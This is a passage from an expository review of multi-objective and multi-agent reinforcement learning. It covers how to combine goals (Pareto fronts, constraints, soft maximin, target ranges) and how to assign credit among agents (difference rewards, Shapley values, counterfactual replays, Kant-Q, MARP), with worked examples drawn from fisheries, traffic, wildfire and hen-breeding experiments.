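The missed compromise matters less if the agent can alternate. Choosing (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both goals. But if the agent strips the orchard on its first turn, there may be nothing left to restore on its second.

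### Searching the Pareto front

A designer who is unsure of the weights can map the Pareto front first and choose a point on it later. The obvious method is to train one model for each set of weights, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that this requires a separate training run and a separate copy of the model for each preference. It instead trains a single model that receives the weights as an input. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* looks for a small portfolio of models that can serve many weightings. However, if every model maximises a weighted sum, the search will miss (4, 4) no matter how many weights it tries.

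*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) presents a method that looks for a point where no small change to the model would improve every goal. For ten goals and a model with ten billion parameters, the method combines the goals in about ten operations, compared with about 10¹² for earlier methods. The resulting trade-off can be lopsided, although the paper calls it balanced. For example, a model that scores 10 on one goal and 0 on another qualifies if no small change would improve both.

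### Constraints and strict rankings

Instead of weighting the goals, a designer can maximise one and require the others to reach a minimum. In the fishery, this could mean maximising the catch on condition that the agents leave an average of at least 50 tons in the lake. A common way to train for this uses a multiplier, λ (lambda):

score = catch + λ × (tons left − 50).

The training procedure raises the weight λ whenever the agents leave less than the required amount and lowers it, but never below zero, when they leave more. The designer therefore has to specify only the requirement, not λ.

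At each moment, however, the agent is still maximising a weighted sum. If the second goal in the earlier example must reach 4 and has weight λ, the outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 10, 10λ and 4 + 4λ, apart from a constant. When λ is below 1, the agent chooses (10, 0), and λ rises because the second goal is 4 short. When λ is above 1, the agent chooses (0, 10), and λ falls because the second goal is 6 above the requirement. Training can therefore swing between the two, spending about 60 per cent of the time at (10, 0) and 40 per cent at (0, 10). The average is (6, 4), which meets the requirement and beats (4, 4) on the first goal, but the second goal is at zero most of the time. For a lake that can collapse, a limit on every month's stock is safer than a limit on the average.

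A strict ranking never trades a more important goal for a less important one. The second goal matters only when options tie exactly on the first, which is rare. Designers therefore add a threshold. The agent first tries to raise safety to a chosen level, and above that level only performance counts. This can make agents too cautious. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, describe earlier tests in which agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful when they were too likely to cross the threshold.

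### Diminishing returns and soft maximin

Smith and colleagues replace the threshold with a curve. They pass each goal's value x through a utility function, and then add up the results:

u(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Gains have diminishing returns, and the penalty for losses grows increasingly steep. The outcome (4, 4) now scores 3.22, compared with 2.40 for each extreme. This is called soft maximin because a goal that is doing very badly dominates the sum, as it would if only the minimum counted, but the other goals still have some influence.

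The curve makes units even more important. A gain of about 4.6 on one goal makes up for a loss of 1 on another, but making up for a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 190 million. Measuring the same goals in smaller units can therefore make the agent far more cautious. In an earlier workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas explain that they designed their curves for values mostly between −3 and 3. They suggest rescaling each goal so that its average distance from zero is 1.

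They tested the curve in four small grid worlds. In two of these, an agent delivers bottles and sometimes drops one. It can pick up the dropped bottle in one version, but the bottle breaks in the other. In the third world, an agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or more slowly by pushing it somewhere it can still move. In the fourth, the agent should close doors behind it. The agents received a task reward and a separate penalty for disturbing their surroundings. The researchers judged them by a third score, hidden from the agents, that counted lasting damage. The table gives the average over 5,000 episodes of learning, in 100 repetitions. I is the ordinary penalty, and 100 × I is 100 times as large.

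| World | Soft maximin, I | Threshold, I | Plain sum, I | Plain sum, 100 × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Box | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |

During learning, soft maximin beat the threshold method in three worlds and did far worse in the one with the box. By the end of training, the two methods performed equally well in those three worlds.

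The last column weakens the case for curves. A plain sum with the larger penalty beat the threshold method in all four worlds, by margins ranging from slight to large, and came close to soft maximin in the three where soft maximin did well. Much of the plain sum's poor performance therefore came from its weights. But a designer would have to know the right weights in advance, and soft maximin depended less on the scale of the task reward. With breakable bottles, it scored between 5.51 and 6.54 as that scale varied by a factor of 10,000, while the plain sum ranged from 1.35 to 6.01. Soft maximin was much more sensitive to the scale of the penalty. Multiplying the penalty by 100 reduced its score with breakable bottles to −3.49, while multiplying by 10 raised its score in the box world to 10.92.

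The shape of the curve for gains also matters. An older utility function, −e^(−x), barely rises once x is well above zero. In a foraging task with an extra resource that never ran out, the logarithmic version collected more of that resource with very little loss in the others.

Taking the minimum itself is the extreme case. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, place it at the end of a family of averages:

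M = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

For scores of 8 and 2, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 5. As p falls, the lower score counts for more. The result is 4 as p approaches 0, 3.2 at p = −1, and 2, the lower score, as p approaches −∞.

One study trained language models for emotional support using the lower of two scores. At each turn, a fixed judge model scored eight candidate replies for practical help and for warmth, and each reply's rating was the lower of the two. Training then favoured the highest-rated reply over the lowest-rated one. On 406 turns from held-out conversations, the average rating rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and both scores improved. In a price negotiation task, the average rating rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

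The gains lasted only where the starting model stayed unbalanced. In full conversations, the support model kept a clear lead over its starting version for ten turns. In the negotiation task, the lead shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns, because the starting model was already fairly balanced. The experiment also doesn't establish that the minimum is better than the sum, because Tu and colleagues compared their models with versions without this training, not with a model trained in the same way on the sum. The same judge supplied the training signal and the test scores.

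*RVPO* (2026) uses a variance penalty instead. Its average scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, were higher than those of an existing method for handling several rewards, and it worked with up to 17 criteria at once. With so many goals, a strict minimum can cause what Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis, where every possible action is bad for some goal, so doing nothing always looks best. They suggest that the agent then ask a human.

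### Target ranges

Some goals become harmful when pursued too far. An animal needs enough water but not too much, so its body keeps the amount within a healthy range. Biologists call this homeostasis, and a designer can imitate it with a reward that decreases when a quantity moves above or below its target range.

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested such goals on a grid of five by five squares. He compared random moves, handwritten rules, nine configurations of standard reinforcement learning and the language model GPT-4o mini. Each reinforcement learner trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. The language model had a single trial per task and learned only from its message history. These are the scores when the layout kept changing:

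| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Eat from a supply that regrows | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Share one food tile | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

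The agents learned to find food but not to stop eating. The handwritten rules show that the range tasks are possible, but not whether more training or a different learning method would have helped. Even with a fixed layout, the best trained agent scored only −72.91 on keeping food in range. Random moves did best with the regrowing supply because, as in Perolat's orchard, an agent that is slow to find food gives the food time to spread.

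*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid to test whether language models could balance goals without having to find food. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps, in ten runs per task. The models received each reward separately, along with the full history. In the homeostasis tasks, each level had a target of 100 and drifted at random. A deviation of more than 10 carried a penalty of 10 points per unit.

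Both models mostly succeeded with one level. With two independent levels, they sometimes kept both near their targets for dozens of steps and then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 above its target. In another run, it consumed larger and larger amounts and finished 10,978 above target. The models could only add to a level, so to correct an excess they had to wait for the level to drift down, which they had done without trouble when there was only one.

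In another task, the models split up to ten units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. By the published formula, the harvest was worth about 254 points over the whole run, compared with about 337 for an even split. The imbalance penalty on the last step alone was 460. An explicit hint to balance the stocks improved performance, but some runs still failed.

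Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested small models from 2024 and published selected runs and raw logs rather than failure rates. The runs are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen or whether newer models share them. Two proposed causes are that the models copied their own recent actions and that their original training added rewards linearly, which favours extremes. Neither has been tested directly. The experiment also only showed the models a curved score during a task, which is a weaker intervention than training them on that score.

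### Can a single reward express any set of goals?

If a designer has to turn several goals into one decision anyway, a single reward might be enough from the start. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories of events, or between gambles over histories. They proved that a reward based only on the latest step can represent the preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

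- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of C into both A and B doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

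The first four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step can then be the change in the utility of the history so far. The product in the earlier example could be a single reward in this sense, equal to 16 at the end of a run that reaches (4, 4) and 0 at the end of any other run. A sum of soft-maximin utilities would also work. The reward only has to depend on each goal's running total.

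Constraints on averages, however, can break independence. Suppose plan A catches 1 ton and exactly meets the limit on stock, while plan B catches 5 tons and falls 1 ton short. A is better, because B isn't allowed. Now mix each plan with an equal chance of plan C, which catches nothing and leaves 2 tons to spare. Both mixtures meet the limit on average, so the one with B is now better, because it catches an average of 2.5 tons and the one with A only 0.5.

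Strict rankings can break continuity. If safety always comes first, no chance of disaster is small enough to accept for one more apple. Scalar reward, which is a single number, always makes some small enough risk acceptable. If a disaster loses a million points and an apple gains one, a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster is worth taking for an apple. Vamplew and colleagues consider the inability to express strict rankings a serious limit of scalar reward. A defender can reply that almost every action carries some risk, so an agent that refused all such trades could hardly act at all. This reply is persuasive against strict rankings of probabilities, but less so against safety thresholds, which permit action above a chosen level of safety.

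Vamplew and colleagues also make the practical argument that an agent that learns about each goal separately can change its behaviour almost at once when the designer changes the weights. An agent that has only received the total reward has no record of which goal each reward came from. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns whether a suitable reward exists, not how easily an agent can learn from it or adapt to another.

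They also point to animals. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, but it has given animals separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which work on different timescales. This is good evidence that separate signals are useful, but weaker evidence that one number could not represent the result, since an animal still has to choose one action at a time.

Separate rewards create a problem when many agents interact. An ordinary game with finitely many players and actions always has at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (possibly random ones) in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Vamplew and colleagues note that a game may have no equilibrium when each player has several goals.

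## How does one agent learn from a score that belongs to the whole system?

A sum, a product or a constraint turns many outcomes into one score for the whole system. To learn from this score, each agent has to work out which of its own actions raised it, even though other agents' actions also affect it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

### Team rewards

A team reward gives every agent the same score, usually the sum or average of the agents' individual rewards. No agent can increase its team reward by making the group do worse, but each agent's own actions account for only a small part of the score it receives.

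Suppose each of N agents picks one of two actions at random every round, and the better action adds 1 to the team's total. If an agent compares the average total after each of its actions, the expected difference is 1. But the other agents' choices move the total with a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/2, which is 1 in a team of five and about 7 in a team of 200. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, the agent has to try each action about 2(N − 1) times, which is 8 times in a team of five and 398 times in a team of 200. Scoring the team by its average instead of its sum doesn't help, because that shrinks the difference and the noise by the same factor.

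*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured this noise in a congestion game, in which agents choose among resources and share the penalty for overloading them. The variance of an agent's learning signal rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. A weak signal can be as harmful as a noisy one. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a simple team game in which the noise falls as the team grows, but the signal falls faster, so the chance that a learning step goes in the right direction shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves that credit assignment fails in the limit of very large teams, which explains how several smaller teams can do better than one team of all the agents.

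The other agents are also learning. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent can treat the others as part of its environment if their behaviour is fixed, but not if they are all changing at once. An action that worked well an hour ago may work badly now because the agent's teammates have changed their behaviour.

### The difference reward

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a way to remove much of the noise. Their difference reward pays an agent the system's score, G, minus the score the system would have had without that agent's action:

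Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except agent i's).

The subtracted term depends only on the other agents' actions, so if agent i changes its action and the others keep theirs, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. Any such change that raises the agent's reward therefore raises the system's score. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early account of this work, calls such a reward "factored". An agent trained on it has the same incentives as an agent with an altruism weight of 1.

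The subtraction also removes noise, because the other agents' choices affect both terms. In the example with two actions, their effects cancel completely. The total minus the total without agent i is agent i's own 0 or 1, so the agent needs to try each action only once, however large the team.

A designer can subtract from the system's score any term that doesn't depend on the agent's action. One version subtracts the score the system would get if the agent's action were replaced with a fixed default. Another subtracts the average score over all the actions the agent could have taken. Both give the right incentive, but they can leave very different amounts of noise. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* tested them with 100 to 1,000 agents. Each agent controlled one inaccurate measuring device and chose whether to include it in a group, with the aim that the group's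 errors would average out to nearly zero. Agents with a team reward had difficulty learning. Agents whose reward subtracted the average did best, and with 1,000 devices they beat a simple search by a factor of about twenty. With a fixed default, adding devices improved results no faster than it did with random selection.

Giving each agent the right incentive doesn't guarantee the best result for the group. When each agent is doing the best it can given what the others are doing, none can raise the score alone, but two might by changing together. Suppose a box is too heavy for one robot, and neither of two robots is lifting it. A robot that starts lifting alone gets a difference reward of zero, so the reward gives it no incentive to lift.

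### Ten drivers and two roads

Ten drivers can each take one of two roads. If n drivers take road A, each spends n minutes on it. Road B always takes 10 minutes. Road A is never slower than B, and it is faster if even one other driver takes B. Selfish drivers can therefore all end up on A, for a total of 100 minutes, and none of them would save time by switching alone.

If x drivers take A, the total is x² + 10(10 − x), which is lowest at x = 5. To work out the difference reward, compare this total with the total if one driver had stayed at home. Without a driver on B, the total falls by 10. Without a driver on A, it falls by

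x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1.

This is the driver's own x minutes plus one minute of delay for each of the x − 1 other drivers. The difference reward penalizes the driver for both.

| Drivers on A | Minutes each on A | Charge to each on A | Charge to each on B | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 76 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | – | 100 |

With five drivers on each road, a driver on A faces a charge of 9 and would face 10 on B. A driver on B faces a charge of 10 and would face 11 as the sixth driver on A. No driver would gain by moving, but under any other split at least one driver would. Moving from B to A would raise the driver's charge by 1, the same amount by which the total would rise, from 75 to 76.

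The result is efficient but not equal, since half the drivers travel for 5 minutes and half for 10. The difference reward ignores whatever the system's score ignores, and this score is a plain sum, so it doesn't measure how evenly travel time is divided. The reward also still contains some noise, because the charge on A rises by 2 for each extra driver there, which makes a driver's reward depend partly on what the others do.

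Auction theory has a similar charge. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, participants pay for the loss their presence causes everyone else, which for each of the five drivers on A would be 4 minutes. Garrido-Merchán matches this payment to the subtracted term in multi-agent learning.

### Why not divide the score fairly?

The difference charges add up to 95 minutes, but the total is 75, so they are not shares of the total. Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result, do add up to the total. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

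With five drivers on A, the first to join adds 1 minute to the total, the second adds 3, and the others add 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5, so each driver on A is charged 5 and each driver on B is charged 10, which adds up to 75. With x drivers on A, the Shapley charge is always x, which is the driver's own travel time and what selfish drivers already minimise. Dividing the total fairly has therefore removed the incentive to avoid delaying others, and all ten drivers can end up on A again.

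*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives the general condition for a correct training signal. If a designer measures contributions by deleting agents, only an agent's contribution to the full group, called the difference reward, is guaranteed to be a correct signal. The Shapley value is also a correct signal if the designer averages over what the missing agents would normally do instead of deleting them. But the Shapley value takes a lot of computation, because ten agents form 1,024 possible groups and 200 agents form more than 10⁶⁰. The difference reward needs only one extra evaluation per agent.

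### What the counterfactual costs

Even one extra evaluation per agent requires knowing what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. In a simulator, this means restoring an earlier moment and running it again. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a wildfire simulator built for this purpose. In it, eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) try to contain a fire that spreads partly at random. At each step, the simulator removes one agent's firefighting, replays the step with the same random events, and rewards the agent for the burning it prevented.

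The two runs need to have the same random events. When the events were independent, the variance of the reward was 934 times as large, and almost half the rewards were negative, even though firefighting in this simulator can never make a fire worse.

Moghaddasi trained agents with four signals, using eight random seeds for each. The burn score measures how long the average part of the map burned, so lower is better. It was 26.6 per cent with a team reward, 24.7 per cent when agents earned a reward for any firefighting at or next to the flames, and 20.9 per cent with the difference reward. The difference reward produced a lower burn score than either of the other two in all eight paired runs.

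The reward covers only one step at a time. An agent that clears a strip of ground therefore gets no credit for a fire that the strip stops later, and an agent could in principle earn more by letting a fire grow and then fighting it. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's current action, but it does depend on its past actions, which affect how much burning there is to prevent.

The fourth signal came from a critic, a network that predicts the team's future score for each action an agent could take. Credit is the prediction for the chosen action minus the average prediction over all the agent's actions. This method, known as COMA, needs no replays, but it scored 27.0 per cent, no better than the team reward. Four of the trained critics explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's score, but the credit calculated from their predictions was 9 to 42 times too large.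 They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic that predicts a score of 100 to within 2 can still be useless for credit if one agent's choice changes the score by only 0.1.

Replays are harder still for teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the obvious method as too computationally demanding for long texts and looks for baselines that need less computation. *COSAC* (2026) estimates credit for agents that work one after another, using the same batch of team runs for every agent, without a critic or extra scoring. Removing an agent can also give misleading credit. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe a region of an image, and another agent combines their descriptions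 into a report. When one description is missing, the change in the report's quality also depends on how well the combining agent handles an incomplete set of descriptions, which it has never had to work from.

Ben-Gal and Tong studied teams in which every model answers a maths problem, a router picks one answer, and only that answer is graded. Rewarding only the chosen model encourages models to be chosen rather than to help the team. If two models are both right and the router picks the first 80 per cent of the time, the first receives an average reward of 0.8, although the team would do just as well without it. They tested an alternative that estimates how the team would have done without a given model, using agreement among the answers to infer which ungraded ones are right. In one role, this reduced the noise in a model's updates to 41 per cent of its level under the team reward with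 three models, and to 9 per cent with nine.

With nine models, the copy trained on this estimate beat the copy trained on the team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At a learning rate where 4 of 10 team-reward copies collapsed, none of the copies trained on the estimate did. The advantage over rewarding only the chosen model was not statistically clear, but the router in this test chose at random, so no model could learn to get itself chosen. In a separate test with three models, less noisy signals didn't improve training. Estimates can also be noisier than the team reward. With a trained router that strongly favoured some answers, one estimate was about 15 times as noisy because it divided by the small probabilities of the other answers.

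Yang and Liu use a formula for an efficient state of the system instead of counterfactuals. Engineers often have such a formula for systems like power grids and data centres. The method gives each agent a signal showing whether its action moved the system towards that state, and the noise in this signal stops growing once there are about 100 agents. They used it to train 1,500 agents in a cloud-computing simulation. The method works only where someone already knows roughly what the system should look like.

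### Team rewards in the fishery

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested team rewards on the GovSim fishery with 5 to 200 agents. The lake grows with the group, so the sustainable catch stays at 10 tons per agent. Each month, every agent asks for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tons. The agents learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has turned out in each situation. During training, an agent usually takes the action with the highest value in its table, but sometimes explores by choosing at random, with a frequency called the exploration rate.

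After a million training steps, the researchers switched exploration off and let the agents fish for up to a year. The table gives averages over five training runs. Kant-Q is the researchers' own learning rule.

| Training | Exploration rate | Months, 5 agents | Tons each, 5 agents | Equality, 5 agents | Months, 200 agents | Tons each, 200 agents | Equality, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
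| Own catch | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Team average | 0.1 | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Team average | 0.3 | 12.0 | 62 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 24 | 0.62 |
| Team average | 0.5 | 12.0 | 2 | 0.84 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 0.5 | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 1.0 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 |

With five agents and little exploration, the team reward nearly worked. The lake lasted all year, and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each out of a possible 120. The catch was unequal because a team average doesn't depend on who catches the fish. With 200 agents and the same setting, the lake collapsed in the first month.

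At an exploration rate of 0.5, five agents kept the lake stocked by hardly fishing. A random request averages 21.25 tons, so an agent that explores half the time asks for about 10.6 tons a month through exploration alone. That is already more than the lake can sustain, so the best planned catch is zero. At a rate of 0.3, random requests average 6.4 tons per agent, and the best planned catch from a full lake is about 5.2 tons. At 0.1, it is about 8.8 tons. The agents learned to ask for an average of 0.2 tons at a rate of 0.5, 5.2 at 0.3 and 9.4 at 0.1. They had apparently learned to ask for less to allow for each other's random catches, and they stayed that cautious when the random catches stopped.

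No such pattern appears with 200 agents. From a full lake, they requested an average of 18.8 tons at an exploration rate of 0.5, 21.4 tons at 0.3 and 28.1 tons at 0.1. The first two averages are close to the 21.25 tons expected from random choices.

The agents failed to learn restraint even though their reward made it worthwhile. An agent rewarded with the team average has an altruism weight of 1, and at the discount factor used here, 0.9, a weight of about 0.56 is enough to make restraint worthwhile in a group of any size. If all 200 agents plan to take 10 tons and explore a tenth of the time, each agent sees the other 199 agents' combined catch vary from month to month with a standard deviation of about 87 tons. An agent that takes 15 tons instead of 10 changes the total by 5 tons, which is small compared with that variation. With four other agents, the standard deviation is only about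 12 tons.

Large groups can also get stuck overfishing. If the other 199 agents already ask for more fish than the lake holds, one agent's restraint doesn't change the team average, because the others take the fish it leaves. A difference reward would not help at that point either, since the lake would be just as empty without that agent.

### Learning only when everyone acts alike

Kant-Q takes its name from Kantian equilibrium, the economist John Roemer's term for a situation in which all agents take the action that each would want everyone to take. An agent using Kant-Q keeps a table of how well it does when everyone takes the same action. After each step, it finds out whether all the agents took the same action, and updates the table with its own reward only if they did.

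This removes the credit assignment problem. When everyone takes 10 tons, an agent's own catch shows how well "everyone takes 10 tons" works, and the agent doesn't have to separate its effect from anybody else's. The agent doesn't need to be altruistic either, because its table has no entry for taking 50 tons while the others take 10, which might earn it a high reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all the agents' tables converge to the same values, provided every entry gets enough updates.

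Agents that explore separately almost never act alike. With eight possible catches and an exploration rate of 0.5, five agents will all try a catch that none of them currently favours about once in a million visits to a given stock level. For 200 agents, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰. All the agents therefore used the same seed for their random number generators, so they made the same random choice at every training step, and every step tested what happens when they all act alike. When the agents followed their tables after training, in groups of 5, 10, 100 and 200, the lake's stock lasted all year and every agent caught exactly 120 tons.

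Shared exploration is easy to arrange for copies of one AI system, but much harder for agents from competing developers. The agents must also have the same choices, face the same situation and value the shared outcomes equally. For example, it makes no sense to consider what would happen if a trawler and a rowing boat each took 50 tons, because the rowing boat could not take that much.

The rule also doesn't protect against defectors. If one agent always takes 50 tons during training, the others never learn about any other catch, and their later behavior depends on the random initial values in their tables. If a defector joins after training, the trained agents don't detect or punish it. For example, if four trained agents each take 10 tons from a full lake of 100 and a defector takes 50, only 10 tons remain. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest adding a test of whether the other agents follow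 the same rule, and switching to a selfish best response if they don't.

### Summed rewards in a climate economy

Team rewards have also failed in a more complicated setting with far fewer agents. InvestESG is a simulated economy in which companies can spend capital to reduce climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. Climate disasters cost every company money, so each would prefer the others to pay for prevention. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) made prevention 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise even strong green incentives for investors made little difference to the outcome.

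Duque and colleagues then gave every agent the sum of all rewards as its own reward. This worked with up to two companies and two investors. In larger groups, standard learning methods no longer found the policies that maximised total wealth. They suspect that credit assignment is the problem, though they didn't test this directly.

Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, did better. An agent's advantage, A, is how much better an action turns out for it than it expected. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment instead uses

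Aᵢ + βγPᵢ × (sum of Aⱼ over all other agents j),

where β is a constant, γ is the discount factor and Pᵢ is the discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages. βγPᵢ works like an altruism weight that changes with the agent's recent fortunes. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and gives the others 3 between them. If the weight is 0.5, the result is +0.5, and training makes the action more likely. If things have been going badly and the weight is −0.5, the result is −2.5, and training makes it less likely. The method is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account that the others are learning too and tries to influence what they learn.

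Agents trained with Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten. In the standard economy of five companies and three investors, they ended with more total wealth than agents trained on their own rewards, including those with green incentives. They also spent the least on prevention while reducing climate risk to about the lowest level the simulation allows. They spent when risk was rising and shared the cost.

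Duque and colleagues attribute this to a bias early in training. While agents are improving, their expectations lag behind their results, so both their advantages and the weight on others tend to be positive. The bias fades as expectations catch up, but by then it may have steered the agents away from selfish habits. This is a reasonable explanation of why the method beats selfish training, but it is less clear why the method beats the summed reward, which gives others full weight throughout. The training set-ups also differed. The Advantage Alignment agents shared one network among all companies and another among all investors, while the agents trained on their own rewards did not share networks, because sharing made their results worse.

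### Learning step rewards from whole episodes

Some system-level scores, such as equality and sustainability, exist only once an episode is over. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, train a reward model to fill in the steps. Their method is called MARP, for Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, and it has three stages:

1. The agents play whole episodes, and a metric such as efficiency or equality scores each one.
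2. The reward model learns from pairs of episodes. It receives what one agent saw and did at one step, and returns a number. Training adjusts these numbers so that they add up to more over the better episode than over the worse one.
3. Each agent trains on the numbers the model gives for its own steps, and never receives the group's score.

The second stage uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models for chatbots, but applies it to rewards summed over many steps. If agents eat isolated apples more often in bad episodes than in good ones, the model can fit the rankings by giving that action a lower reward. The method therefore assigns credit by comparing many episodes, without replaying any of them.

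In one version, the model adds up the steps of all the agents in an episode. In the other, it compares single agents' records, and each record gets its episode's ranking. The second version's labels are noisier because an agent that behaved badly in a good episode counts as a good example.

Caftory and colleagues tested both versions in the orchard that Perolat and colleagues had used. Agents rewarded for their own apples and trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, stripped the trees and never recovered. Agents trained with either version of MARP recovered and settled into stable cooperation. In the version that adds up all the agents' steps, the reward model learned to give a smaller reward for eating an apple with no others around it, the kind whose loss slows regrowth the most. The other version's reward model showed no such difference, though its agents did about as well.

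The agents' behaviour depends on the metric used to rank episodes. When one version ranked them by efficiency alone, equality steadily fell. When both versions ranked them by efficiency multiplied by equality, equality ended high and efficiency did not suffer. Each new metric requires retraining the reward model, but the rest of the method stays the same.

The PPO agents had an individual reward, so comparing MARP with them is a weak test of the reward model and doesn't show whether MARP would beat a team reward or a difference reward. The algorithm also matters. Using an older algorithm that learns from stored experience, Caftory and colleagues reproduced the recovery that Perolat and colleagues had found, even though they rewarded agents only for their own apples. MARP also stores past episodes, which Caftory and colleagues suggest may help its agents escape.

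The paper presents the method as a proof of concept, since it was tested only in this orchard, with similar agents and an exact metric to rank the episodes. Human judges would be less consistent. A rare action with large consequences would also be hard to identify from rankings of whole episodes, because few episodes would contain it.

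## What changes when selection acts on groups instead of individuals?

Evolutionary algorithms don't need to assign credit to individual actions, because they score and copy whole candidates. A designer who wants agents that are good for a group can therefore score groups without specifying how their members achieve the result.

### Scores, copies and relatives

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes how selection works for robots. Each robot has a genome, a string of values that sets the connection strengths in a small neural network. The network turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The genomes start random, so the first robots do nothing useful. To make the next generation, the algorithm picks fitter robots' genomes more often, mixes pairs of them and changes a few values at random. Within a few hundred generations,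 robots evolved to avoid walls and to return to a charging area before their batteries ran out.

When the robots work in groups, the designer has three more decisions to make:

- whether the score measures a robot's own result or the group's
- whether the algorithm copies single robots or whole groups
- how closely related the members of a group are, from strangers drawn at random to clones with identical genomes.

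"Level of selection" usually refers to the score and the copying. Relatedness can matter just as much, as breeders found with poultry.

### Breeding from the best cage

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. A breeder who keeps the best layers may be keeping the most aggressive hens, because a hen can lay more by harming its cage-mates.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Each cage held daughters of one father, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage did. These are the annual results:

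| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time doubled, while the laying rate of living hens rose by about 30 per cent. By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died about as often as unselected hens that lived alone, at 9.1 per cent.

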